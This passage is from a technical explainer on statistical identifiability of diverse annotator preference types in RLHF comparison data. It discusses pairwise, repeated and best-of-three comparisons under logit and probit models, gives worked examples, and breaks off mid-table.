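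Having at least as many choice shares as unknown scores is necessary but not sufficient to identify the types. Suppose we know in advance that a population consists of two equally sized types with exactly opposite preferences. With ten responses, there are 45 choice shares and only nine unknown scores, but every share is 50 percent whatever the scores are, so we cannot recover the scores from the shares.

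Three types can cancel out without any two being opposites. For instance, answers might explain the same idea with an example from sport, music or cooking. In one population, each third of the people has a different favourite topic and likes the other two equally. In another, each third has a different least favourite topic. If the preferences are equally strong, then for any two topics in either population, a third of the people lean one way, a third lean the other way by the same amount, and the rest are indifferent. Every pair of answers therefore splits 50/50 in both populations. Three answers on each topic would give 36 choice shares for 26 unknowns, but the shares would still be the same for both populations.

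This example depends on exact symmetry, so it may be a rare exception, but the two-type theorem does not prove that such exceptions are rare with three types. Zhang and colleagues say their method could in principle handle more types and leave this to future work.

### More types, with features

If each type's reward is linear in the responses' features, any finite number of types and their shares can be identified under three conditions. No type can be indifferent to everything, no two types can be exact opposites, and the feature differences between responses must vary continuously around zero in every direction. Li, Zhang and Bing proved this in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026). The analyst doesn't need to know the number of types, which can exceed the number of features. The theorem also rules out alternatives with infinitely many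 types.

The last step of the proof uses the accounting from the previous section. If no type has its opposite in the population, nothing cancels and the excess is the whole population. The theorem must also exclude an indifferent type, because such a type is its own opposite and cancels with itself.

In this setting, the population with favourite topics can be distinguished from the population with least favourite topics because responses can blend topics. If the reward gap between topics is 2.2, an all-sport answer beats one that is half music and half cooking 47 percent of the time when people have a favourite topic, and 53 percent of the time when they have a least favourite topic.

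Part of this result follows from older work on neural networks. Doubling the choice share and subtracting one gives

p_1 tanh(β_1·Δ/2) + … + p_K tanh(β_K·Δ/2),

which is the formula for a network with one hidden layer and one hidden unit per type. Li and colleagues point out that Sussmann (1992) and others had already proved uniqueness results for such sums. These networks determine their weights up to the order of the units and changes of sign, and the signs are settled here because population shares are positive. The older results compare only finite lists of types with one another, whereas Li and colleagues also allow continuous alternatives.

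### What the features must do

Identifying even a single type requires features that vary independently. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) proves that one type's weights are identified only if the feature data have full rank, meaning that no feature difference is always a fixed weighted sum of the others.

With two types, there can be more unknowns than pairwise comparisons can determine. Suppose responses have two yes-or-no features, such as whether they include a joke and whether they include a source. Ignoring which response is listed first, two responses can differ in only four ways: only in the joke, only in the source, with one response having both and the other neither, or with each having one. That gives four choice shares, but two types have five unknowns, which are two feature weights for each type and the share of people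 who belong to the first type. Three yes-or-no features give 13 choice shares for seven unknowns, which is enough by this count, but the theorem of Li and colleagues still doesn't apply because the features are not continuous.

According to *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018), Follmann and Lambert (1991) studied a simpler version of this problem, extending earlier identifiability conditions for mixtures of binomial distributions to logistic regressions with random intercepts. In that model, all types share the same feature weights and differ only in a constant added to β·Δ. In comparison data, the constant could represent a habit of picking whichever response appears first, so their conditions apply to types that differ in habit rather than in preferences. Without features, single answers cannot identify these types either, because opposite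 habits cancel out in the totals just as opposite preferences do. With features, K types have K constants, K − 1 free shares and at least one common weight, so the data must contain at least 2K different feature differences.

Auder, Gassiat and Loum (2018), in *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models*, describe a later extension by Grün and Leisch (2008), in which some weights vary between types and others don't, and note that its proofs use the explicit logit formula. Their own theorem lets every weight vary. If features follow a normal distribution and the types' weight vectors are linearly independent, the types can be recovered from the averages of the choice multiplied by one, two or three features at a time. For logistic choices, the proof covers only weights below some unspecified size, although numerical checks suggested that the result holds for weight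 vectors of length up to at least 8. Linear independence means that there can be no more types than features, a restriction that Li and colleagues later removed.

When people do not tend to favour the first response, the averages with two features are zero after one subtracts the part due to the features' variance. The same cancellation hid the variance of tastes in the power series. Separating the types then requires the averages with three features, so the evidence comes from how features combine rather than from the effect of each one alone.

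### Reconciling the two proofs

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that anonymous two-way comparisons do not identify the taste distribution, while Zhang and colleagues proved that such comparisons generically identify two types. These results are compatible because they concern different classes of distribution. The first allows any taste distribution, so a single counterexample is enough to prove it. The second covers only distributions with two types, outside a set of measure zero.

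The counterexample has two types, and it falls in the excluded set. If two types are exact opposites, the second type's score for each response is one divided by the first type's score. With five responses, such a population has five free numbers (four scores and one share), while a general two-type population has nine. Populations with opposite types therefore have no volume in the nine-dimensional space, just as a line has no area. Zhang and colleagues include a similar example in their appendix.

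The impossibility proof therefore shows that binary comparisons are insufficient if tastes can follow any distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, describing binary comparisons as "fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse user preferences, regardless of dataset size". But their own algorithm assumes a finite number of types, and exact comparison data can be sufficient for typical populations of that kind. Their synthetic test of the problem uses the exceptional case, because two of its three personalities are exactly opposite.

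Limiting the number of types also helps in some cases where two types have exactly opposite weights. In the previous section, infinitely many other populations would produce the same choice probabilities as the one with a 60/40 split. If features vary continuously and there are at most two types, only one of those alternatives remains, in which 20 percent have the majority's weights and 80 percent are indifferent. An analyst who was sure that everyone had some preference could rule it out. The limit helps much less with a 50/50 split, because any pair of exactly opposite weights would still produce the same probabilities.

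### Nearly opposite groups

"Almost all populations" here means that the exceptions have zero volume, but real groups may not form in a way that makes near-exceptions rare. People's opinions tend to be correlated across topics, and a company may collect comparisons on the topics that divide its users. Types with nearly opposite preferences could then be common, and the set of populations close to the exceptions has positive volume.

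How close two groups are to being opposites depends on what they agree about. In the earlier example, everyone values accuracy, but half the population has a length weight of 2.2 and the other half has −2.2. The table shows how often people in this population choose a more accurate and shorter response as their shared weight on accuracy shrinks.

| Shared weight on accuracy | Half want short, half want long | Nobody cares about length |
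|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| 1.1 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 50.9% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The types are identified in every row of the middle column except the last. But at a shared weight of 0.1, only 1.6 percentage points separate a deeply divided population from one with no division, so small errors in the measured shares could hide the division.

Li and colleagues also prove that when the shares are estimated, a small error in the shares implies a small error in the types. Their proof requires the sum of any two types' weight vectors to stay at least a fixed distance from zero, which is a stronger condition than ruling out exact opposites. They warn that their bounds may weaken as that distance shrinks. In the table, the sum of the two groups' weights is twice the shared weight on accuracy.

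### Dropping the logistic curve

All of these positive results restrict how a type's choices on one pair relate to its choices on others. If each type can instead have any choice probability on each pair, assuming a small number of types is not enough to identify them. For example, a 58 percent share for the short answer could come from two types that make up 60 and 40 percent of the population and choose it 90 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. The same types could also choose it 70 and 40 percent of the time, or a single type could choose it 58 percent of the time. With two types and five responses, there are 21 unknowns but only ten choice shares, and adding responses widens the gap.

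A mild restriction is not enough either. Fang and colleagues discuss strong stochastic transitivity, which many pairwise models satisfy. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. If two types satisfy this condition strictly, we can slightly raise any one of the first type's probabilities and lower the second type's probability for the same pair, keeping the overall share the same. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow a single probability to be changed freely in this way, because n − 1 scores determine all of a type's probabilities.

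With features, the analyst can drop the logistic curve and still keep some structure. Auder and colleagues assume that choice probabilities rise with β·Δ along some smooth curve that is the same for every type but unknown to the analyst. If feature differences can take every real value in every combination, and no two types have weights pointing in the same or opposite directions, the choice shares determine the number of types and the direction of each type's weights. If the weight vectors are also linearly independent, the shares determine everything, including the curve.

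Extreme comparisons show why the direction of each type's weights can be recovered. When two responses differ enormously, nearly everyone of a given type chooses the same one, so the share of people choosing a response is close to the combined population share of the types that favour it. As the feature difference rotates, this share jumps each time a type starts to favour the other response. The position of the jump gives the direction of that type's weights, and its size gives the type's share of the population. The argument works without assuming a logistic curve, but it requires responses that differ far more than a language model's normally would, and people who choose between them with near certainty.

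Because Auder and colleagues leave the curve unknown, they must also exclude types whose weights point in opposite directions, even if one type's preferences are twice as strong as the other's. Li and colleagues can allow such types because they assume the logistic curve, which connects the strength of a preference to the probability of a choice. Their result for two groups that want opposite things with different intensity therefore depends on annotators' errors following that curve. Researchers can't check this assumption separately for each type, because anonymous comparisons don't show which type made each choice.

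Asking people how much they prefer one item to another, rather than only which one they prefer, could remove some of this dependence. Dhawan, Mao and Pananjady (2023), in *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences*, study two exactly opposite types using these numerical margins. The sign of a margin depends on the unknown type, but its size still shows how far apart the two items are, so the opposite types no longer look like people who are guessing. However, margins would not separate the populations with favourite and least favourite topics, because each pair of topics produces the same mixture of margins in both populations.

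## How much does it help when each person makes several comparisons?

When an annotator compares the same short and long answers twice, we learn how often people disagree with themselves, which we can't learn from any number of anonymous comparisons. In the evenly divided population, half the annotators pick the short answer 90 percent of the time and the other half pick it 10 percent of the time. Two annotators chosen at random disagree 50 percent of the time, but one annotator who answers twice gives different answers only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. If everyone were guessing, both figures would be 50 percent.

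### Noise, ties and lasting disagreement

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota build a general model around this comparison. The model assumes no reward function or logistic curve, and it treats each question (a prompt with two responses, A and B) separately. Each annotator has a type z that stays the same across answers. On a given question, an annotator of type z prefers A, prefers B or has no preference, with probabilities that depend on z. Having no preference covers ties, indecision, refusals and pairs the annotator finds impossible to compare.

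Write a(z) for the chance that a person of type z has no preference, and m(z) for the chance that they prefer A minus the chance that they prefer B. Three numbers summarise the population:

μ = E[m(z)], τ = Var[m(z)], α = E[a(z)].

The average preference μ runs from −1, if everyone prefers B, to 1, if everyone prefers A. The persistent disagreement τ measures how much types differ in their leanings, and α is how often people have no preference.

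Most interfaces force a choice, and the model assumes that people without a preference then toss a fair coin. The share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous choices determine μ. They leave τ and α free within two limits,

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination inside these limits belongs to some possible population. If 58 percent of people pick the short answer, for example, μ is 0.16 and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.97.

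Repeats remove the uncertainty about τ. Score an answer Y as 1 for A and −1 for B. For a person of type z, each answer has mean m(z), and if the two answers are independent given the type, their product has mean m(z)². Averaging over the population gives E[Y₁Y₂] = μ² + τ, and therefore

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = τ.

Random noise doesn't contribute to the covariance, because it changes from one answer to the next. Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves. In the opening example, m(z) is 0.8 for one type and −0.8 for the other, so τ is 0.64 and the difference between the two rates is 50 − 18 = 32 percentage points.

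Repeats don't reveal α, because someone whose preference changes at random looks the same as someone who has none and tosses a coin. An abstain option does reveal it, since α is the share of people who abstain. But the abstain option can't separate two lasting camps from a single group of people who keep changing their minds. Three extreme populations show why the developer needs both:

| Population | Share choosing A when forced | Same person disagrees when asked twice | Share abstaining when allowed |
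|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The fair-coin assumption is optimistic. If people without a preference tend to pick, say, the longer response, the forced-choice share depends on both μ and α, and anonymous data no longer determine even the average preference. A high τ could mean either that people value different things or that they consistently read the question in different ways.

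### How many answers the model needs

Saravanan, Salla and Kota imagine a developer who uses these numbers to decide what to do about each question. If α is above some threshold, the developer asks for more information. If α is low but τ is above its own threshold, the developer personalises, and if both are low, the developer treats the disagreement as noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any question's true τ or α and the corresponding threshold. To sort all Q questions correctly with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to collect the following for each question:

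| Kind of data | Sufficient number per question |
|---|---|
| Anonymous forced choices | (128/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) |
| Repeat pairs from the same person | (32/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) |
| Answers with an abstain option | (2/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) |

Abstentions need the fewest answers because they measure α directly, whereas estimating τ means subtracting one estimated quantity from another.

The test of the rule used 360 simulated questions, a third of each kind, with both thresholds at 0.15. Each question had 512 anonymous answers, plus between 2 and 64 each of repeated answers and answers with an abstain option. The anonymous shares carried no information about a question's kind, so anonymous answers alone did no better than chance. Adding only repeats identified lasting disagreement but missed absent preferences, and adding only the abstain option did the reverse. Only adding both reliably identified all three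 kinds.

The bounds require far more data than the simulation, which aimed only for good average accuracy. Here Γ is 0.13, so the bounds call for about 81,000 anonymous answers, 20,000 repeat pairs and 1,300 abstention answers per question to sort all 360 questions correctly with 95 percent probability. With 64 repeat pairs, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, so roughly one in seven of the pure-noise questions should still look like lasting disagreement. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real annotators behave this way.

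### What one repeat adds to the logit model

Knowing τ for one question doesn't determine the types. The two camps in the opening example have a τ of 0.64, but so does a population in which 32 percent always choose the short answer, 32 percent always choose the long one and 36 percent guess. One way to learn more is to ask different people about different pairs and rely on the Bradley-Terry model to connect the pairs.

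Under that model, a person with weights β disagrees with themselves on a repeated pair with probability

2σ(β·Δ)[1 − σ(β·Δ)] = 1/2 − 2h(β·Δ)²,

where h is again the logistic function minus one half. Averaged over the population, the squared term has the series

E[h(β·Δ)²] = E[(β·Δ)²]/16 − E[(β·Δ)⁴]/96 + ….

This series contains every even power from the second upwards, while the series for anonymous shares contained every odd power. Repeated questions therefore provide exactly the moments of the taste distribution that are missing from anonymous shares, including the variance of the weights. If tastes are bounded and the feature differences fill an open set around zero, asking each person a single question twice identifies any taste distribution, however many types it has.

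The four populations that anonymous comparisons could not tell apart illustrate this. In the table, each preference a person has corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2, and the tone pair is a warm and a plain answer of equal length.

| Population | Short beats long | Same person disagrees, length pair | Same person disagrees, tone pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer short, 40% prefer long | 58% | 18% | 50% |
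| 40% prefer short, 20% prefer long, 40% indifferent | 58% | 31% | 50% |
| 20% prefer short, 80% indifferent | 58% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% prefer short, 40% want a warm tone, 40% a plain one | 58% | 44% | 24% |

This result relies heavily on the logistic curve, which determines how a type's choices on one pair relate to its choices on every other pair. More comparisons per person can make that assumption unnecessary.

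### Repeating one question

Without the logistic curve, very different types can produce the same 58 percent share for the short answer, but a second comparison by each person helps tell them apart. In a population split 60/40 between two types, 49 percent of people pick the short answer both times if the types pick it 90 and 10 percent of the time, and 36 percent do if the types pick it 70 and 40 percent of the time. With only one type, 34 percent do. A third comparison lets us solve for the types without knowing these candidates in advance.

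Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the chances that a person picks the short answer once, twice in a row and three times in a row. In the first of those populations they are 0.58, 0.49 and 0.4378. If there are two types, their choice probabilities are the two roots of some quadratic equation p² = sp − t. Averaging this equation over the population, and then averaging it again after multiplying through by p, gives

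M₂ = sM₁ − t and M₃ = sM₂ − tM₁.

The solution is s = 1 and t = 0.09. The roots of p² = p − 0.09 are 0.9 and 0.1. Since the average is 58 percent, the first type must make up 60 percent of the population.

With K types, there are K choice probabilities and K − 1 free shares to estimate, which makes 2K − 1 unknowns. The order of a person's answers carries no information, so N repeats of a question provide only N numbers, M₁ to M_N. Identifying the types therefore generally requires each person to answer the question at least 2K − 1 times, or seven times if there are four types.

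That number is also enough if no two types have the same choice probability on the question. Suppose two populations of K types had the same M₁ to M_{2K−1}. Subtracting one population from the other leaves positive and negative weights on at most 2K different choice probabilities. The weights sum to zero, and so do the weights multiplied by each power of the probabilities up to 2K − 1. The coefficients of these 2K linear equations form a Vandermonde matrix, so the only solution is for every weight to be zero, which means the two populations are the same. *Modeling Missing at Random Neuropsychological Test Scores* (2023) traces the study of this one-question case to Teicher in 1961.

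The calculation assumes that we know the maximum number of types. M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the same for the two equal camps with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent as for the population in which 32 percent always choose the short answer, 32 percent always choose the long one and 36 percent guess. We need a fourth comparison per person to distinguish them. All four times, 32.8 percent of the first population and 34.3 percent of the second choose the short answer. In general, 2K comparisons per person are enough to distinguish K types from every alternative, including those with more types. With 2K comparisons we can compute the average of (p − p₁)² × … × (p − p_K)², which is zero only if everyone's choice probability is one of p₁ to p_K.

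### Asking different questions

A developer would rarely show someone the same pair seven times, and asking about different pairs is more efficient. If everyone compares the same set of pairs, about 2 log₂ K + 1 different pairs are enough to identify a typical population of K types. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) established generic identification for models of this kind, using Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables.

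To apply Kruskal's theorem, take three questions and list, for each type, the probability of every possible answer to each question. For each question, find the largest number k such that any k types have linearly independent lists. If the three numbers satisfy

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

then the joint frequencies of the three answers determine the types' answer probabilities and their shares, up to relabelling.

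A two-way comparison has two possible answers, so k is at most 2. Three comparisons therefore total at most 6, which is enough for only two types. To cover more types, we can treat several comparisons as one question with more possible answers. With four types and five comparisons, we can group the comparisons into two pairs and a single one. Each pair has four possible answer patterns, and for almost all populations the four types' lists of pattern probabilities are linearly independent, so k is 4 for each pair. The remaining comparison has a k of 2 if no two types answer it with the same probability. The total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which meets the theorem's requirement of 2 × 4 + 2. In general, for K types, each of the first two groups needs at least log₂ K comparisons, rounded up, to have at least K possible answer patterns.

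The same grouping explains why repeating one question is less efficient than asking different ones. When a person answers one question g times, only the number of times they chose A is informative, and that number has g + 1 possible values, whereas answers to g different questions can form 2^g patterns. With repeats, a group therefore needs K − 1 answers to have K possible values, so two such groups and one more answer make 2K − 1 in total again.

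| Types | Answers per person to one repeated question | Different questions that suffice for almost all populations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |
| 16 | 31 | 9 |

The two approaches can also be combined. According to *Modeling Missing at Random Neuropsychological Test Scores*, if each person answers every question N times, the logarithm in the count changes from base 2 to base 1 + N. Three questions, each asked three times, would then be enough for four types.

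The smaller number of questions is not always enough, and the exceptions could matter for preferences. Suppose two types agree about accuracy and tone but not about politics, and only one of the questions is political. Linking each person's answers doesn't help separate these two types, because nothing else a person says predicts which side they take. At least three of the questions must divide the two types to separate them. If 2K − 1 of the questions divide every pair of types, the data identify every population, and *Hadamard Extensions and the Identification of Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2021) reports that in general no smaller number is enough. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) gives counterexamples with fewer such questions. An algorithm in *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (2023) uses the same arrangement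 of two groups and one extra question. It guarantees recovery with K − 1 dividing questions in each group, though about log₂ K per group are typically enough.

### Why two answers are not enough

If each person answers two questions, the answers form a two-way table of frequencies, and many different sets of types can produce the same table. With two types, there are five unknowns (four choice probabilities and one share) but only three free frequencies. With a third question, there are seven unknowns and seven free frequencies.

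The populations with favourite and least favourite topics can be told apart from three answers per person, but not from two. Repeating a single pair of topics never separates them, however often people answer, because for any pair, each population has one third who choose the first topic 90 percent of the time, one third 50 percent and one third 10 percent. Asking each person once about each of two different pairs doesn't separate them either. But if each person compares sport with music twice and sport with cooking once, 25.3 percent of the population with favourite topics choose sport every time, compared with 21.0 percent of the population with least favourite topics.

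Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, reach the same threshold for economic choices, following earlier applications of Kruskal's theorem by Allman and colleagues and by Dardanoni and colleagues. Their analyst knows only which options each type might choose and which it never would. For example, vegans never choose meat. For each of three choice occasions, v is the largest number such that any v types could each choose a different option. If the three values of v add up to at least 2K + 2, the data generically identify the types' shares and choice probabilities. They state that two occasions are not enough and that more than three neither help nor hurt, but the claim about more than three holds only once three occasions meet the condition. With only two options per occasion, three occasions can meet it for at most two types, and further occasions help because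 the analyst can group them.

Linked answers also let us match equal-sized types across prompts, whereas anonymous data could only identify them on each prompt separately. If the same people answer questions about both prompts, their answers show which preferences go together. Once a common set of questions has identified the types, we can ask only some of the annotators a new question. We then count how often each pattern of common answers occurs with each new answer. These frequencies give a system of linear equations for the types' choice probabilities on the new question.

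### Recovering one person's reward

All these results concern the population, and they don't require us to know any individual's preferences. Recovering one person's reward needs much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues consider someone whose choice probabilities P₁, …, P_m are known for m pairs with feature differences Δ₁, …, Δ_m. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, inverting the logistic function gives

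β·Δᵢ = log[Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)] for i = 1, …, m.

These are m linear equations in the person's d weights. They have only one solution if the feature differences span all d dimensions, which requires at least d comparisons. If the features are the internal representation of the smallest GPT-2, the person must compare at least 768 pairs.

But a single answer to each pair doesn't supply these probabilities, only a 0 or a 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. Fitting a logistic regression to the answers avoids the need to repeat each pair, but 768 answers would still be too few. With 768 linearly independent feature differences, some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, whatever the answers are. Scaling up those weights always improves the fit, so no finite weights fit best. The estimate becomes stable only when the person makes many more comparisons than there are features.

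Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that this solution would require the number of responses per user to grow essentially to infinity as reward models become richer. That is a fair objection to fitting each person separately, but identifying the distribution of tastes requires only two answers from each person under the same linear logit model, regardless of the number of features.

Once we have identified the types, we can estimate which one a person belongs to without fitting their reward from scratch. In the population where 60 percent of people pick the short answer 90 percent of the time and the other 40 percent pick it 10 percent of the time, someone who picks it once has a 93 percent chance of belonging to the larger type. After three short answers, the chance is 99.9 percent. After one short answer and one long one, it is back at 60 percent.

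A similar saving is possible without discrete types if people's rewards share some structure. Suppose each person's weights are an individual mix of five common reward functions, as in low-rank reward modeling. When people each compare two different pairs with small feature differences, the average of h(β·Δ₁)h(β·Δ₂) is close to Δ₁ᵀE[ββᵀ]Δ₂/16, so we can use linked answers to recover E[ββᵀ], the matrix of average products of every two weights. This matrix has rank at most five, and its columns lie in the space spanned by the common rewards. Two answers per person can therefore be enough to find that five-dimensional space, though they give little information about where any one person lies within it. Once the space is known, each person has five unknowns instead of 768. If the population consists of types with linearly independent weights, the rank of the matrix is the number of types.

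### When people remember their answers

Every result so far assumes that a person's answers are independent once we know their type. This assumption can easily fail when the same comparison is repeated exactly, because people may remember their first answer. Suppose nobody has a preference, but on the second showing 64 percent of people recall their first answer and repeat it, while the rest guess again. Across the whole population, second answers differ from first answers 0.36 × 50 = 18 percent of the time, the same rate as in the opening example. The formula for τ then gives 0.64, even though nobody has a lasting preference.

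Showing people the same comparison a third time can reveal some of the ways earlier answers affect later ones. If answers are independent given the type, their order doesn't matter, so short-short-long should be as common as short-long-short. In the opening example, each occurs 4.5 percent of the time. If people instead repeat their most recent answer 64 percent of the time and guess otherwise, short-short-long occurs 7.4 percent of the time and short-long-short only 1.6 percent. A clearly negative covariance between repeats is also a warning sign, because τ is a variance and can't be negative. It would suggest that people are deliberately varying their answers.

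Neither check detects people who guess once and then stick to their guess. If 64 percent of a population without preferences do this and the rest guess afresh each time, their choices match those of a population in which 32 percent always want short answers, 32 percent always want long ones and 36 percent don't care, no matter how many times the same pair is repeated.

Comparisons on new pairs can help distinguish a real preference from a remembered guess. Someone who prefers short answers will tend to pick them on other prompts too, whereas a remembered guess about one pair doesn't predict the choice on another. Different questions are therefore safer than exact repeats as well as more efficient, but they don't guarantee independence. An annotator might decide on the first question to favour short answers for the rest of the session, and the data would look the same as if the preference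 were permanent.

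## What do choices among three or more responses add?

Suppose each annotator sees one short answer and two long ones, and picks the best of the three. Annotators who guess pick the short answer a third of the time. In the evenly divided population, the half who prefer short answers pick it 82 percent of the time and the half who prefer long answers pick it 5 percent of the time, for an average of 44 percent. The first group is 48 points above a third, but the second is only 28 points below it, because a share can't fall below zero. With two responses, guessing gives a share of a half, and opposite preferences move it up and down by the same amount, so they cancel out. One choice among three responses per person can therefore reveal a division that can't be seen in anonymous pairwise comparisons.

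### Why opposite preferences stop cancelling

Let t be a person's reward for one response, and let every other response on the screen have a reward of zero. If p is the probability of picking the first response, the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models both give

dp/dt = p(1 − p) and d²p/dt² = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

If half the population has reward t and half has −t, the straight-line effects cancel and only the curvature remains. With two responses of equal reward, p is 1/2 and the second derivative is zero. With three, p is 1/3 and the second derivative is 2/27, so the share rises as the two camps move apart:

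| Size of the opposite rewards | Share picking the response over one other | Share picking it over two others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.425 |

The probabilities in the last column come from e^t/(e^t + 2), which equals σ(t − log 2). Choosing among these three responses is thus equivalent to an ordinary pairwise comparison with t reduced by log 2, or about 0.69. The reduction is the same for everyone, and the analyst knows its size.

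A two-way comparison with a known offset common to everyone would work just as well. If every annotator valued one response an extra 0.69 for reasons unrelated to the disputed feature, two responses would be enough to produce the last column. The shared weight on accuracy provided such an offset in the earlier example, where people agreed about accuracy but disagreed about length. These offsets are hard to create on purpose. A developer could pay annotators a small bonus for picking one response, but the bonus would be worth more to some people than to others. A third response supplies the offset automatically if people choose as the Plackett-Luce model assumes.

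### The theorem for mixed logit

In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved that multinomial logit choices identify the taste distribution without any assumption about its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for RLHF with four conditions.

The first condition is that the moments of the taste distribution do not grow too fast. Let m_l be the average of ‖β‖^l, where ‖β‖ is the length of a person's weight vector. Every m_l must be finite, and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. This requirement, called Carleman's condition, guarantees that no other distribution has the same moments. It holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions and for any finite list of types. It fails for the lognormal distribution, which economists often use for coefficients whose sign they know.

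The features of the responses must also fill an open set around zero, much as in the earlier results for two-way comparisons. People's tastes must be independent of both the prompts and the responses they are shown, as Chidambaram and colleagues note. A company that already tailors its answers to each user would violate this condition. Finally, each person must choose from at least three responses.

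A series like the ones for anonymous and repeated comparisons shows how these conditions work together. Take two responses with the same features and a third that differs from them by Δ. The share of people who pick the third is

1/3 + (2/9)E[β·Δ] + (1/27)E[(β·Δ)²] − (1/81)E[(β·Δ)³] − (5/972)E[(β·Δ)⁴] + ….

Every power of Δ appears in this series, because each coefficient is a multiple of an Eulerian polynomial evaluated at −2, and the only rational number at which these polynomials can be zero is −1. (With two responses, the evaluation point is −1, and every second polynomial is zero there.) The derivatives of the share at Δ = 0 therefore give all the moments of β, and by Carleman's condition only one taste distribution has those moments. To separate the spread of tastes from their average, the analyst can average the shares for Δ and −Δ, which removes the odd powers.

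The same four populations that tie on every anonymous comparison show the difference. As before, each preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2.

| Population | Short beats one long answer | Short is picked over two long answers | Warm is picked over two plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer short, 40% prefer long | 58% | 51% | 33% |
| 40% prefer short, 20% prefer long, 40% indifferent | 58% | 47% | 33% |
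| 20% prefer short, 80% indifferent | 58% | 43% | 33% |
| 20% prefer short, 40% want a warm tone, 40% a plain one | 58% | 43% | 41% |

Fox and colleagues emphasise that their proof needs only local variation in the features, whereas related proofs rely on features with a very large range. That suits language models, whose responses can't be arbitrarily long or inaccurate. But local variation also means weak signals. If the two camps' rewards for a response are 0.2 and −0.2, their disagreement raises its share by only 0.15 percentage points, and the higher moments depend on even finer details of the curve. The theorem guarantees that exact shares determine the whole taste distribution, but recovering that distribution from a real dataset is much harder.

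### Best-of-three choices and correlated tastes

Ternary choices also identify the correlated probit model, with its normally distributed utilities. Suppose everyone's utility for response 1 is zero, while utilities for responses 2 and 3 have an average of zero, a standard deviation of one and a correlation of ρ. Every pair splits 50/50 whatever ρ is. But the share who pick response 1 as the best of three is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π):

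| Correlation between tastes for responses 2 and 3 | Share picking response 1 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 43% |

When the same people like both responses 2 and 3, those who dislike one tend to dislike the other, so more of them choose response 1.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this works for any means and any covariance matrix of full rank, after the usual normalisation of location and scale. They begin by turning choices into rankings. Someone who prefers 2 to 3 either likes 2 best of all or likes 1 even more, so

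P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3) = P(2 beats 3) − P(2 is the best of three).

The same subtraction gives the probabilities of all six rankings of three responses. The pairwise shares already give the ratio of each pair's average utility gap to its standard deviation. With those ratios fixed, the probability that two gaps each favour a specified response rises steadily with the correlation between the gaps, so the correlation can be worked out from the ranking probabilities.

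The remaining unknowns are the standard deviations of the gaps between responses. The gap between responses 1 and 3 is the gap between 1 and 2 plus the gap between 2 and 3, so the three standard deviations behave like the sides of a triangle whose angles depend on the correlations. The angles determine the triangle's shape but not its size, so the standard deviations are known only up to a common scale factor, as usual. With more than three responses, each set of three has its own triangle. If two sets share a pair of responses, their triangles share a side, which puts them on the same scale. The analyst can therefore move from set to set and recover the whole covariance matrix up to scale.

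Identification can still depend on small differences. The three models from the earlier section matched on every pair. With correlations of 0.29, 0 and −0.30, they predict that response 1 is chosen as the best of three 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 percent of the time, respectively. The result also assumes that tastes are normally distributed. If the population consists of a few groups with distinct tastes, the fitted covariances summarise which tastes go together but don't show how many groups there are.

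### Types without features

Identifying a finite number of types over a fixed set of responses requires neither assuming a normal distribution nor measuring features, but it may require choices among more than three responses. Suppose people disagree about one response and everyone is indifferent among the others. Let w be the exponential of a person's reward for the disputed response, with the other rewards set to zero. When the disputed response appears alongside m others, the share of people who pick it is the population average of w/(w + m).

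Sets of up to L responses therefore provide L − 1 numbers, one for each m from 1 to L − 1. With K types there are K values of w and K − 1 free population shares, or 2K − 1 unknowns, so L must be at least 2K. Zhao and Xia (2019) used populations of this kind in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* to prove that choices from sets of up to 2K − 1 responses cannot identify every mixture of K Plackett-Luce types. Two types need sets of four, and three types need sets of at least six. Fox and colleagues' theorem avoids this limit by letting the features vary continuously, which gives the analyst a whole curve rather than a few points on it.

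Knowing how large the types are does not always solve the problem. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, give an example in which one type is known to make up two-thirds of the population. Again there is one disputed response, and everyone is indifferent among the rest:

| | Two-thirds pick it over one other | One-third pick it over one other | Overall, against one other | Against two others | Against three others |
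|---|---|---|---|---|---|
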